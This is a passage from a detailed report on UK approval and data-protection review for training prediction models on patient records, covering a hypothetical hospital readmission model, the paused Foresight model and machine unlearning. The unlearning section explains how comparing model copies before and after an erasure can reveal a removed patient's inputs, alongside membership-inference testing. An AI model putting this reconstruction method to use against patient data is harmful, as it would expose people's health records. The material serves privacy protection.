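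Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients, or 20,000 people, have opted out, which leaves 380,000. If a minority group of 10,000 people opts out at three times that rate, 1,500 of its members drop out of the data and its share falls from 2.5% to about 2.2%. This small change would matter more if the people who opted out had different patterns of readmission, which the team could not check without their records. Poor consultation may make the problem worse. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026), from its data advisory group, mention anecdotal evidence that opt-outs rise significantly when patients have too little involvement.

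CAG's published decisions show how demanding it is in practice. In one case, Cardiff University wanted to study who takes up genetic testing, using the records of 50,000 to 100,000 people (Confidentiality Advisory Group, *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee*, 2025). CAG asked for a simpler information sheet and more public involvement, and suggested a two-month opt-out period. The applicants presented the study at a Women's Institute branch, where they mainly asked whether the sheet was readable, and they reported no discussion of using confidential information without consent. CAG still advised support, on condition that they raise the subject and report back at the first annual review, by which time the data could already have been transferred. It was stricter with a bowel cancer database at Oxford, which could receive no confidential data under the new support until CAG had approved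 its full communications plan and patient materials.

Section 251 support also brings continuing duties. The Health Research Authority's *Standard conditions of support* (2026) limit use of the information to the purposes in the application and forbid disclosures, at aggregate or patient level, that "may inferentially identify a person". This wording is broad enough to cover a model that lets an attacker work out who was in the training data. If the attack tests found such a leak and the hospital still released the model, the hospital could lose its section 251 protection.

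The rest of the UK has different arrangements. Wales uses section 251 and CAG, but not the national opt-out. Scotland has its own Public Benefit and Privacy Panel. Northern Ireland has no equivalent body, so a Belfast hospital would need patients' consent or data that no longer counted as confidential patient information.

### The order of work

The committee gives its opinion before anyone has trained the model, so the hospital cannot yet show that the model is safe to release. It can only describe how it will find out. For that reason, the hospital should ask for approval to train the model and to release it only if it passes stated tests. The work could go in this order:

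1. Finish the data map, the re-identification estimate and a first risk assessment, and get the DPO's advice.
2. Take the plan to a patient panel. The same meetings can serve the DPIA, the ethics committee and CAG if they cover both the lack of consent and the company's copy.
3. Apply to the ethics committee and CAG at the same time. CAG can consider the application first, but support has to wait for the committee's favourable opinion.
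4. Add both bodies' conditions to the DPIA and ask the DPO to look at the changed version.
5. Once the HRA has given its overall approval for the study to start, tell patients, wait for opt-outs, and then extract the records.
6. Train and test the model. Add the results to the DPIA, tell the committee if they contradict the application, and only then decide about the company's copy.

Applying to the committee and CAG in parallel saves some time, but neither is especially slow. The committee should give a first outcome within 30 days, and CAG's median time for a full review of research was 26 days in the last quarter of 2025. A two-month opt-out period would take longer than either review.

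The table shows what has to pass between the reviews.

| Subject | What the committee and CAG need from the DPIA | What may have to go back into the DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | The share of coded histories that are unique, and why the data are not anonymous | New limits on fields or on who can see them |
| The trained model | The planned attack tests, the result that would block release, and who decides | Conditions on the company's copy and its uses |
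| Patient groups | Who is missing from the data, and where predictions may be worse | Extra fields needed for testing, such as ethnicity |
| Opt-outs | The last date on which the hospital can remove someone | The list of people who opted out, which is itself personal data, and the new size of the dataset |
| Information for patients | Draft notices, and any exemption from telling patients individually | The approved wording and the dates of publication |

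A favourable outcome in one review does not override an unfavourable outcome in the other. An unfavourable ethics opinion stops the project even if the risk scores in the DPIA are low. A favourable opinion does not make unlawful processing lawful, and section 251 support permits the hospital to disclose records but does not require it to. Under American rules, which state the same principle explicitly, an institution's officials may reject research that a review board has approved but may not approve research without the board's approval.

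Disagreements over details are more likely. Suppose the committee wants the hospital to write to every patient, but the DPO objects that a letter about a psychiatric admission could reach a relative. The hospital, as controller, decides what to propose next, perhaps a general letter with no clinical details, or posters and a local press notice. It cannot use the DPIA to overrule the committee, so it has to get the committee's agreement to the alternative and then make sure that the DPIA and the ethics file describe the same plan.

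### Who reads the DPIA

In England, the ethics committee is unlikely to ask for the hospital's DPIA. The Health Research Authority (HRA)'s *What good IG looks like and how to evidence it in IRAS*, a draft guide to applying for NHS research approval, tells sponsors not to submit DPIAs because reviewers do not normally expect to see them. The HRA's governance reviewers, who check data protection for the whole study, rarely ask for details. Hospitals that take part in someone else's study should not expect to receive the DPIA either.

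Many studies will not have a DPIA of their own. The Health Research Authority, in *GDPR Guidance* written with the medicines regulator, expects regular sponsors to assess their standard systems and then check that each study fits them. Sponsors should consider a separate DPIA when a study departs from those systems, for example by using a new technology. This makes sense for a routine survey, but the readmission project needs its own DPIA because an assessment of ordinary statistical work would not cover memorisation or the company's copy. The draft guide supports this view by warning sponsors not to assume that safeguards for analysing study data also cover training.

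Irish guidelines for clinical trials of medicines lead to a similar arrangement. The law firm William Fry reports in *DPIAs, Clinical Trials and AI* that neither ethics committees nor hospital DPOs are responsible for reviewing a trial's DPIA, and that the committee reviews a statement of compliance instead. This spares volunteer committee members from reading a long technical document and stops every hospital from reopening the same questions. But a committee can then learn that the sponsor considers itself compliant without learning which risks remain. However, Beaumont Hospital's *Research and data governance* describes a Dublin ethics committee that works closely with the hospital's deputy DPO on the studies it approves.

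In England, people outside the hospital do look at confidentiality, although each body assumes to some extent that another has checked it. CAG examines the case for using records without consent, the notices and opt-outs, and the security standards of the organisations involved. The HRA's governance reviewers ask when the data stop being personal and what prevents re-identification.

None of the reviewers has to test the hospital's factual claims. Suppose the application says that the coded histories are anonymous to the university because it has no key and its contract forbids re-identification. HRA guidance says that data shared on those terms are unlikely to be personal data for the recipient, although a mix of details can still identify someone. A governance reviewer could reasonably accept the claim, and the ethics committee takes information on trust. The DPIA includes a calculation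 showing that almost all the mothers with three deliveries are unique in the data, but neither the governance reviewer nor the committee has read it.

This gap would take little work to close. The draft guide already asks sponsors to summarise the findings of any study-specific DPIA on AI. The hospital could use two pages of its application to report the uniqueness figures, its planned attack tests, the highest residual risks and any DPO advice it rejected.

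### The complaint that review is slow and repetitive

Gilbert and colleagues heard this complaint at their workshop on AI projects in the NHS. Teams from three trials, each involving several hospitals, described their attempts to get local approval, and specialists in AI and information governance discussed what had gone wrong. Some companies and study teams had created a job just for completing and managing DPIAs, because each hospital had a different process. Hospitals asked for overlapping documents, or for their own version of a form with the same title. NHS England had produced a national DPIA template, but few seemed to use it.

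Some delays were circular. A hospital's clinical safety team might wait for an approved DPIA while the people approving the DPIA waited for the safety team to sign off. One participant said it was easier to run a first human trial of a drug than to evaluate an AI product already on the market.

The workshop also found that hospitals disagreed about who was a controller and when data were effectively anonymous. These differences are harder to dismiss as bureaucracy. Each hospital is legally responsible for its own decisions, and the risks may vary with its computer systems and how it plans to use a product. Staff who approve a project also take on personal risk and get little credit if it succeeds, which encourages caution. But if two hospitals send identical records to the same recipient under the same terms and only one calls them anonymous, one of the hospitals is probably wrong.

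This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how common or how long the delays are. The organisers invited people who develop, study or use AI, along with governance staff and policy specialists. They did not report how many days each approval took or whether the extra checks prevented any harm. The three trials also tested AI products in several hospitals, so a single hospital training a model on its own records would need fewer local approvals.

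Beaumont Hospital and RCSI's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for Research and Clinical Trials* (2023) highlights the questions that also appear on the hospital's ethics form, but tells applicants to answer them again in full. Staff return incomplete forms. In the Health Research Authority's *Streamlining Data-Driven Research (SDDR)*, an AI applicant complains that even changing one letter of code had needed new approval. It would be more sensible to agree beforehand which changes matter. Retraining the readmission model on clinical letters would affect patients' privacy, unlike correcting a spelling on a login page.

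### The complaint that review is too thin

A committee that takes an application on trust relies on the applicant to recognise the problems, and researchers may not see all of them as part of research ethics. In interviews for the 2021 study *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use*, AI health researchers discussed their own ethical decisions mostly in terms of privacy, storage, consent and collecting no more data than necessary. They were aware of AI's wider effects on society but tended to treat them as a separate subject. An applicant who thinks this way could describe encryption thoroughly but leave out what happens to patients whom the model wrongly scores as low risk.

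Committee members may not be trained to notice the omission. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* notes that a 2017 review of 66 studies and 106 ethics courses included no targeted training on AI in healthcare. This is weak evidence about committees today, since far fewer AI studies would have reached them before 2017. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* provides more direct evidence from Tanzania, where members of health research ethics committees said written policies helped them to be consistent. But most committees relied on national guidelines that did not explicitly cover some issues AI raises, so members had to use their own judgement.

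One remedy is to put specialists on the committee. *Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law* summarises an Indian guideline that calls for experts in AI and law on committees that regularly deal with AI, and for continuing training in machine learning. UK and US committees can already call in outside experts. For the readmission project, an hour with someone who has attacked medical models would probably be more useful than a permanent member with a general interest in AI. But the committee has to realise that it needs the help, and it has little reason to ask if the application simply calls the model "anonymous".

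Interviews and reviews of training cannot show how often committees make bad decisions about AI, or how often two committees would disagree about the same project. A better test would be to send several committees the same application with a known flaw, such as an untested claim of anonymity, and count how many notice it.

Both complaints can be true. Ten hospitals can each demand a form about encryption, and none of them may ask whether the model has memorised a patient's record. Cutting the repeated forms would save time, but the model would still need to be tested for memorisation.

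### Attempts to join the reviews

The most ambitious proposal was *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It set out a process for the proposed National Medical Imaging Platform, an NHS collection of scans that companies and universities would apply to use. Applicants would first write an assessment describing their system, the people it could affect and the ways it could cause harm. A data access committee would filter the applications, and workshop participants would then question the remaining assessments and suggest harms the teams had missed. Each team would revise its assessment before the committee decided whether to release the scans. The platform would publish the finished assessments, and teams would update them after any major change to the model.

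This process would have filled several gaps between a DPIA and an ethics review. A committee outside the project would have read the whole assessment and could have refused access to the data. People outside the team would have judged the possible harms, and the public could have compared the team's promises with what it later did. The process might not have exposed a false technical claim, because workshop participants cannot tell from a description whether a model leaks records.

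It would also have given applicants another document to complete, and the institute acknowledged that such assessments were largely untested. The only one it knew of in use was a 60-question form for Canadian government systems, for which four completed assessments were available online. A single hospital would struggle to copy the British design, which relied on central funding for workshops and a central place to publish the results.

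Algorithmic impact assessments have not become a standard part of research approval in England. CAG does not list one among the required documents in its 2026 guidance, and the HRA does not ask for one in its draft guide. The HRA instead asks sponsors to describe how they will deal with bias, explain the system's outputs and keep humans in charge.

Recent reforms have tried to reduce repeated checks by different hospitals. The NHS R&D Forum's *Joint IG awareness statement* (2023), issued with the HRA, was meant to stop hospitals from repeating a DPIA review that the sponsor had already done. Gilbert and colleagues cite this statement, yet their participants still met different demands at every hospital, so guidance alone may not change much. The HRA then tested its draft guide, whose motto is "assure once, rely many times", in a pilot that closed on 30 April 2026 (Health Research Authority,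 *Pilot*). Sponsors can put their data protection information in one annex, and participating hospitals should accept it in that format and check only local matters.

If it works, a sponsor with 20 hospitals will no longer have to answer the same security questions 20 times. But if the national reviewer accepts a wrong claim that a model is anonymous, all 20 hospitals will rely on it, and no local specialist will have a reason to check again. It would be fair to use some of the time saved to have an expert examine the attack tests for models that will leave the NHS.

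Under its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the Health Research Authority (HRA) intends by 2028 to improve the AI knowledge of ethics committee and Confidentiality Advisory Group members, make decisions more consistent and clarify which AI projects count as research. It also wants to cut by 20% the share of people who report duplication when setting up a study. The HRA has not set a target for how often reviewers catch false or untested claims.

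## The Foresight model: approvals for training on 57 million patients' records

In the readmission project, one hospital holds the records and is responsible for the plan. No single organisation had that role for Foresight, a real model. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it on the coded records of about 57 million people in England, under a data agreement that covered 16 universities and many other projects. The universities announced the work in May 2025, and NHS England paused it within a month because GPs objected. The dispute since then has been about who approved this use of the records and for what purpose, not about a leak.

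### What Foresight predicts

Foresight predicts the next event in a medical history much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word in a text. The team turned each coded event, such as a diagnosis, an admission or a vaccination, into a token and put the tokens in date order. Given a patient's history so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It can generate a possible future for that patient by repeatedly selecting a token, adding it to the history and predicting again. If it generated 100 futures for one person and seven included a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk would be 7%.

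The readmission model predicts only readmission. According to a researcher's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), Foresight can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time. This makes it more useful but also makes its purpose harder to define. Because Foresight generates patient histories, someone could also try to make it reproduce a real patient's.

McCool reports in *UK researchers to train generative model on 57 million health records* that the training data held more than 10 billion events, including GP consultations, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is about 175 events per person. According to ZME Science, the team planned to test predictions of over 1,000 conditions using records from 2018 to 2022. This left the 2023 records for checking the predictions.

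All of this took place in NHS England's Secure Data Environment. The environment lacked the computing power for a model of this size, so the team set up the environment's first cluster of graphics processors, with support from Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks. King's College London stressed in its announcement that the model and the patient data would stay in the environment, under NHS control.

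### The register entry

Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute, runs a public register of projects that use health data. Foresight's entry, *CCU078*, lists a start date of 3 December 2023 and gives 22 December 2023 as the date of both the latest approval and the data release.

The entry lists 29 datasets, all from England. They include hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths, dispensed medicines, maternity care, talking therapies, mental health services and several heart disease registers. The entry describes the data as "de-personalised"; under data protection law, they were pseudonymised. The dated maternity events are a particular concern because, in the calculation for the invented hospital, three delivery dates were enough to single out almost every mother.

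One dataset, "GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research", caused most of the later trouble. It contains coded records that the health service collected from GP practices in 2020 to help with the pandemic. Researchers could use it only for purposes related to Covid-19.

The entry gives mixed evidence on whether Foresight met that condition. The title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the summary mentions predicting who will catch Covid-19 and preparing for future pandemics. But the statement of public benefit promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". It suggests using the model to find people at high risk of any disease or emergency admission and to simulate clinical trials of medicines. It also links the project to the government's ambition for British-owned AI. A reader could fairly see Covid-19 as either the project's main subject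 or merely the reason the data were available.

### One agreement for many projects

The team used NHS England data under an agreement for COVID-IMPACT-UK, a research programme on Covid-19 and other health conditions, rather than applying for its own. HDR UK applied for the agreement through a centre it runs with the British Heart Foundation. The agreement named 16 universities as controllers, including UCL and King's College London, but did not name HDR UK as one. Individual projects went to the programme's own approvals board, and each received a number such as CCU078.

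An umbrella agreement made sense in 2020, when researchers needed answers in weeks. Its weakness is that the health service reviews the programme but lets the programme decide what belongs in it. The minutes of 12 June 2025 from NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) list the earlier reviews. Advisers to the health service discussed the agreement at 20 meetings between May 2020 and November 2022, but not again until 22 February 2024, two months after the date of Foresight's approval. The list gives only dates, so it does not show whether anyone mentioned Foresight at that meeting.

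A professional advisory group for the GP data held two of the 20 meetings. The later one was on 28 July 2021, more than two years before the register's start date for Foresight. On this record, the group had no opportunity to consider a generative model.

### The DPIA and the ethics approval

Foresight needed a DPIA because it used health data on most of the country's population, but neither the register entry nor the June 2025 minutes identify one for it. These documents don't show whether somebody wrote a DPIA for the model, relied on one for the whole programme, or relied on NHS England's assessment of its secure environment.

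The choice of assessment affects which risks were considered. A 2020 DPIA for an epidemiology programme would probably have covered analysts studying coded records and exporting tables. There would have been little reason for it to cover whether a model could memorise a patient's history. An assessment of the secure environment would cover who can log in and what may be exported, but not whether a general prediction model fits a Covid-only purpose.

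Controllers in the UK have no general duty to publish a DPIA, so an outsider cannot infer much from not finding one. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) raised this problem in its July complaint to the ICO, pointing to NHS England's unfulfilled promise to publish the DPIAs for a different system, the data platform supplied by Palantir. The group also objected that the health service's register of data uses had one line from 2020 about the Covid programme, which could not have described a project that began in 2023.

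The ethics position is a little clearer. Papers from the programme cite a 2020 approval for the whole programme from a research ethics committee in north-east England, about three years before Foresight. The "other approval committees" field in the register entry is empty, but this is weak evidence that no other committee reviewed the project. The fields for funders and dataset names are also empty, even though the datasets appear elsewhere in the entry. The team may also have relied on the exemption, then still in force, for researchers who cannot identify the patients.

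*Foresight* (2022), the first version of the model, used records from two London hospital trusts and a public American dataset. For one of the trusts, South London and Maudsley, the paper names the Oxfordshire committee that approved the database for secondary analysis and the oversight committee that controls access, and explains that patients can opt out. This is much better documentation than the entry for CCU078 provides. But the Oxfordshire committee's approval, which has a reference number from 2008, was for a database, not a generative model. So neither version's documentation shows that an ethics committee considered what is distinctive about Foresight.

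### The announcement and the pause

NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) reproduces the announcement of 7 May 2025, which presented Foresight as a pilot that could predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses across England. The announcement mentioned Covid-19 vaccination as an example of the data. Most readers would have understood that the NHS was building a general tool for preventing disease.

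*Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the version from UCL's hospital research centre (NIHR UCLH BRC), described the records as data from which personal information "has been stripped away". This was misleading because it would have led readers to think that the records were anonymous and that data protection law no longer applied.

Many GPs learned from the publicity what had happened to their patients' records. The joint committee on GP computer systems of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had told it the pandemic data were being used to train an AI model (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). In an email of 29 May, the committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO.

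NHS England agreed to the pause. The 5 June 2025 minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) record that the organisation's Data Protection Office was reviewing the data sharing within the secure environment. NHS England welcomed the committee's comments and promised to improve how it handled such projects and to make them more visible. It had already told the research team that no new projects could start under the agreement, but eight final projects were awaiting approval. These now went to the advisory group, a step Foresight had not gone through.

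The June minutes do not include the review's outcome. Without it, NHS England has not publicly answered the GPs' central question of whether training Foresight fell within the agreement.

### The advisory group's meeting of 12 June 2025

The advisory group includes both independent members and NHS England staff. It advises but does not make the final decision. On 12 June NHS England asked it whether each of the eight remaining projects should go ahead. For each project, the group considered whether Covid-19 was central enough to justify using the GP data.

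| Project | Subject | The group's advice |
|---|---|---|
| CCU099 | Heart disease and cancer screening in people with severe mental illness | Supported |
| CCU102 | Emergency department visits for dental problems | Majority opposed, two in favour |
| CCU103 | Use of health care by people with an irregular heartbeat | Supported |
| CCU104 | Effects of the pandemic on stroke and dementia | Supported |
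| CCU107 | Prescriptions for stroke survivors | Majority opposed, two in favour if the link to Covid-19 was clearer |
| CCU108 | Simulating how to detect and manage disease of the aorta | Majority opposed, two in favour |
| CCU109 | Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | Supported |
| CCU110 | Unplanned hospital use in the last year of life | Four opposed, one unsure |

The group found that half of the projects met the emergency standard on the Covid-19 question, so it did not reject most of them. Campaigners' accounts of the meeting have leaned towards saying that it did. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 post that discusses Foresight at length, maintains that most of the projects needed improvements because their original case did not meet even the emergency standard. The group did criticise all eight documents for not making clear which datasets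 the researchers would use, so "most" understates that problem. It also thought that a revised version of the dental project might fall within scope. By medConfidential's account, the researchers later rewrote their applications, and the group advised NHS England to check any future changes carefully.

Even a four–four split is uncomfortable for a programme that approved its own projects. It shows that a second group of readers could disagree with researchers about scope in half the cases. Not all eight projects had completed the programme's process, however, so the meeting does not show that its board would have passed the four that the group opposed.

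The group also asked whether any of the eight projects would use AI, and suggested that NHS England find out from the applicant. This was a month after the publicity about Foresight, and the papers the group received evidently did not make it clear. Several projects planned to develop models of some kind. The group wanted their applications to mention the models openly, and wanted the controllers to know what people would use the models for after the projects ended. It was also concerned that the training would be hard to repeat once the programme closed and the data were no longer available.

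If Foresight had come before this meeting, a narrower version limited to outcomes of the pandemic might have passed, but the version in the public announcement would have had a much harder time. The group opposed the aorta project partly because Covid-19 was an addition to wider work, and the register describes Foresight in terms of all diseases in all individuals, which invites the same objection. However, the group supported the mental illness project even though it noticed that Covid-19 could be a secondary aim there.

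### What medConfidential alleges

The complaints about Foresight run together several issues, and the evidence for them varies.

| Statement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The project had access to GP data that were for Covid-19 purposes only | Register entry and minutes | Documented |
| Nobody told the GP committee about the training | The committee | The committee's own account; NHS England's reply promised better visibility |
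| The work went beyond Covid-19 research | medConfidential | Allegation |
| HDR UK acted as a controller | medConfidential | Allegation; the ICO reportedly found that it did not |
| The project did not follow NHS England's rules | medConfidential, describing the ICO's investigation | A finding reported second-hand |
| The model may contain patient data | medConfidential | Allegation; the register and June minutes mention no test |

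NHS England and the researchers have mostly answered by pointing to the secure environment. According to the slides, the model's predictions would also stay there, the data were available only for Covid-19 research, and industry partners could not see the records or the model or influence the research questions. If this is right, and nothing in the minutes contradicts it, these restrictions address the fear that a technology company had obtained the nation's medical records. The GPs' objection remains, because purpose limitation applies to what researchers do with data inside a secure environment as well as to what they take out.

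The dispute over who was the controller is harder to settle. By medConfidential's account, HDR UK told the ICO that it made no decisions about access and that NHS England decided everything. The ICO accepted this and treated NHS England as the controller. medConfidential argues that the researchers' 2026 paper contradicts HDR UK. The paper directs requests for data to an HDR UK email address and credits the head of the programme with having "coordinated approvals for and access to data within the secure environment".

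An email address is weak evidence, since a controller can ask someone else to handle enquiries. The programme's approvals board is better evidence for medConfidential, because deciding which projects may use the data is close to deciding what the data are for, and that is a controller's decision. But the board belonged to a programme with 16 universities behind it, so HDR UK was not necessarily the one deciding. The agreement also named those universities as controllers, including the two that trained Foresight, so NHS England cannot have been the only organisation with duties unless the agreement was wrong. This confusion is a serious problem for a DPIA, because each organisation could reasonably assume that another had written it.

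medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that very large models embed patient data in a way no one can check. A model of Foresight's type could plausibly embed patient data, but saying no one can check is too pessimistic, because tests with held-out patients and planted labels can measure memorisation in such models. Results from the smaller model trained on Boston hospital records were mostly reassuring, but they may not hold for Foresight, because memorisation risk depends on the records, the size of the model and what an attacker already knows.

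### The ICO and the 2026 preprint

The ICO's position is known mainly through its critics. medConfidential reports that the ICO was already investigating a complaint from the British Medical Association when the group briefed it, and that the investigation found the project had not followed NHS England's rules. It says the ICO still accepted Foresight as a Covid-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was one, and it harshly criticises this reliance. If its account is accurate, the finding on scope rested on the applicant's own assurance, a weakness that ethics review shares.

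The investigation report does not seem to be public, according to medConfidential. The ICO has released a little information under freedom of information law. Its log entry for *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and shows that it withheld part of the information in September 2025. It is therefore unclear which rules the project broke, or how serious the ICO thought the breach was.

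In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. In the passages that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full training dataset. They had also generated predictions for Covid-19 outcomes and measured their overall accuracy. They had not yet asked to export those results, so the environment's output checkers had not reviewed them.

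This is reassuring for patients because it means that neither the model nor its predictions had left the secure environment. medConfidential itself accepts that no outputs had left.

medConfidential asks how anyone could praise the model in May 2025 if no checked results existed. Much of the announcement was about what Foresight could do in future, which didn't require results. But medConfidential also quotes a claim in NHS England's case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which suggests there was evidence. The GP committee and the public were asked to weigh the use of patients' records against benefits that nobody outside the project had been able to examine.

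Foresight was still paused in the latest accounts from NHS England and medConfidential. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* has a notice of the pause, and now describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". In posts published after the preprint, medConfidential says that nobody has submitted the project for a new approval. It alleges that HDR UK asked to move the work to a Welsh secure environment.

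According to medConfidential, a Direction in 2026 authorised uses of the GP data beyond Covid-19. This could remove the main objection to a future version of Foresight, though the researchers would still need approval under the current terms. The Direction does not settle whether the training in 2023 to 2025 complied with the old terms, and patients who accepted an emergency collection may not feel that a later rule change resolves their complaint.

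### Which review would have caught what

Someone outside the programme needed to consider the question of scope before the data were released. The advisory group dealt with eight projects in part of one meeting, so the delay would have been small compared with a pause of well over a year. A DPIA could have raised the same question if it had compared the purpose in the register entry with the terms of the data agreement. But the applicants would have written the DPIA, and they already believed that Foresight was Covid-19 research, so it would have been a poor substitute for review by someone with the power to disagree.

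GPs should have been consulted, since NHS England had a professional advisory group specifically for this dataset. A DPIA that recorded whose views the controller had sought would have shown that the group last discussed the agreement in 2021. Telling the GP committee in late 2023 might have led to a refusal, or to a version of the model without GP records. Either outcome would have been easier to deal with before training than after it.

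The description of the data as stripped of personal information should have been rejected at the re-identification stage. A count of unique maternity histories would have been enough to show the problem, without an attack on the dataset. The data protection officer could then have corrected the press release, if it had been sent to them. Press offices are rarely part of a DPIA, even though the announcement is often the only account of the processing that patients see.

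An ethics committee was best placed to judge whether a programme approved in 2020 still covered the work. A model that can predict how anyone's medical history will continue poses different risks from a study of stroke during the pandemic, even though both use similar records. The programme needed a rule that sent such a change back to the committee, which might have readily approved it on condition that the model was tested for memorisation.

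Output checks could not have caught memorisation before the pause, because nobody had asked to take the model out of the secure environment. The test for memorisation needed to be planned before training, and it is too late to plant random labels for the versions already trained. The team could still compare patients inside and outside the training data, provided that it kept some patients out. NHS England would have to allow limited access for this comparison. It has a good reason to do so, because it must eventually decide whether to keep or delete the trained versions, and that decision depends partly on whose records they contain.

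## Keeping the assessment accurate and checking a finished file

Foresight had problems partly because a research programme from 2020 was training a generative model three years later. Article 35(11) of the GDPR covers this kind of change. Where necessary, a controller must check whether it is processing data as its DPIA describes, and must do so at least whenever the risk changes. The law sets no review interval, so a DPIA without a review date can go unread for years.

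### What should reopen the file

An ethics approval covers the study described in the application. In the UK, a team needs the committee's agreement before it makes a substantial change, and section 251 support covers only the uses described in the application. American investigators may not change approved research until the board agrees, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. A project that was exempt from ethics review has no committee to review changes, so its team has to notice when a change ends the exemption, for example when an analyst joins who can look up patients by name.

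The table applies this to the readmission project.

| Event | What to redo in the DPIA | Ethics committee and CAG |
|---|---|---|
| New data, such as GP records or clinical letters | Data map, reasons for each field, uniqueness figures | Ask before extracting anything |
| Retraining on newer patients | Opt-outs, attack tests and group comparisons | Nothing further if the approved protocol allows it |
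| A new purpose, such as predicting deaths | Purpose, legal basis and necessity | Probably a new application |
| New users, including a supplier's engineers | Access list and contracts | Tell CAG if they can see confidential information |
| Release of the model | Attack tests on the exact file, and the licence | Check the conditions of the approval |
| A better attack | New tests on the current model and on versions already released | Report any result that contradicts the application |
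| An error in the DPIA | The wrong statement and every risk score that relied on it | Tell any reviewer who relied on it |

If the hospital retrains the model every month, it produces a new file each time that last month's attack tests do not cover. Teams can easily miss this because retraining seems routine. Twelve full DPIAs a year would be excessive, but the hospital could borrow an approach from medical device regulation. The 19 June minutes in NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) describe "predetermined change control plans", which let developers make agreed changes to an AI system more efficiently. A DPIA could likewise permit monthly retraining on the same fields, provided that each version passes the same tests. The hospital would reopen the assessment if it added a field or if a version failed a test.

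A better attack is harder to notice, because nothing in the hospital changes. Someone has to look for new research, perhaps every six months, and have the authority to order another test. EDPS (2025) offers EU institutions guidance on AI risks, for use alongside their DPIAs. It covers developing, buying and deploying systems, so an institution could return to it at each stage.

### When a patient opts out or asks for erasure after training

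Suppose a patient registers a National Data Opt-Out a month after the readmission team finishes training its model. The opt-out applies to later disclosures and does not oblige the hospital to recall data it has already used. The hospital would leave her out of the next extract but would not change the existing model. She may well have expected the opt-out to cover that model too, so the public notices should give the cut-off date.

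A request for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR can go further. The hospital normally has a month to respond, and its answer will differ for each place that holds her data:

- *The care record.* The hospital will normally keep this, because it needs the record for her treatment and has legal duties to retain it.
- *The training set.* The engineers can use the key to find and delete her history. The research exemption allows some refusals, but the hospital could hardly argue that losing one patient in 320,000 would seriously impair the study.
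- *The model.* The ICO's guidance on AI does not expect an organisation to delete a model because it has deleted some training data, unless the model contains those data or someone could infer them from it. The hospital therefore needs its attack tests to answer the request.

The hospital plans to destroy the key when the study ends but will keep the training set for another year. It does not have to keep identifying information only to handle erasure requests, but it must act if a patient supplies enough information to be found. A mother who gives her three children's birthdays has probably supplied enough. The template from DPD en xarxa has a heading for the right to erasure, which is a sensible place to record this before the first request arrives.

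### How far machine unlearning can help

The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without their record. For a logistic regression with 300 coefficients, this takes little computing, and the hospital needs no other method. For a large neural network, retraining after every request may take too much computing. Machine unlearning methods aim for the same result with less computation.

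Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed dividing the training data into groups, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. If the hospital split its 320,000 training patients into 20 groups, one erasure would mean retraining one model on 16,000 people, or 5% of the work. But the saving shrinks as requests build up. With r requests spread at random, the expected number of groups to retrain is:

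20 × (1 − 0.95ʳ)

Twenty requests would affect about 13 groups, and 60 would affect about 19, at which point the hospital might as well retrain everything. Each small model also learns from fewer patients, so predictions may get worse.

Another approach is to correct the finished model. In a simple model, training ends when the error slopes for all the patients add up to zero. If gᵢ is the slope for patient i, the slopes for everyone else add up to −gᵢ. One correcting step then gives:

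θ′ ≈ θ + H⁻¹gᵢ

Here θ is the list of parameters and H describes how quickly the remaining slopes change as the parameters change. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo et al., 2020) adds random noise to this method, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how much anyone could learn about the removed person.

The proof does not apply to ordinary neural networks, whose error has no single lowest point. Developers instead use approximations, such as briefly training the network to do worse on the records it should forget. Jamie Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that common evaluations overstated the privacy these methods gave, because they did not use attacks tailored to each record. Zhang and colleagues found, also in 2024, that language models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the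 team stored the parameters less precisely, which is a routine way to make a model smaller. A company could therefore undo an erasure by accident while preparing a model for sale.

Removing a patient's records can also create new risks for other patients. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that when they removed the records most exposed to membership inference, other records became exposed. A hospital that deletes the records its attack tests flag must run the tests again.

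The updated model can also expose the very person who asked to leave. In logistic regression, gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the patient's list of inputs, pᵢ is the predicted probability of readmission and yᵢ is 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

H(θ′ − θ) ≈ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

A company that holds the copies from before and after the erasure can work out the removed patient's inputs if it can estimate H from similar patients. Bertran and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2024, and simple models were especially vulnerable. Full retraining does not prevent them, because the company can still compare the two copies. The hospital should collect requests, remove many people in one update and add new patients at the same time, so that the difference between the copies mixes many records. It would have to balance this against the deadline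 for answering each person.

Unlearning can reduce the work of honouring deletion requests while a model stays inside the hospital. It is a poor basis for promising a patient that nothing of their record remains in the model, particularly once someone outside the hospital has a copy of it.

### An inaccurate DPIA for a national data store

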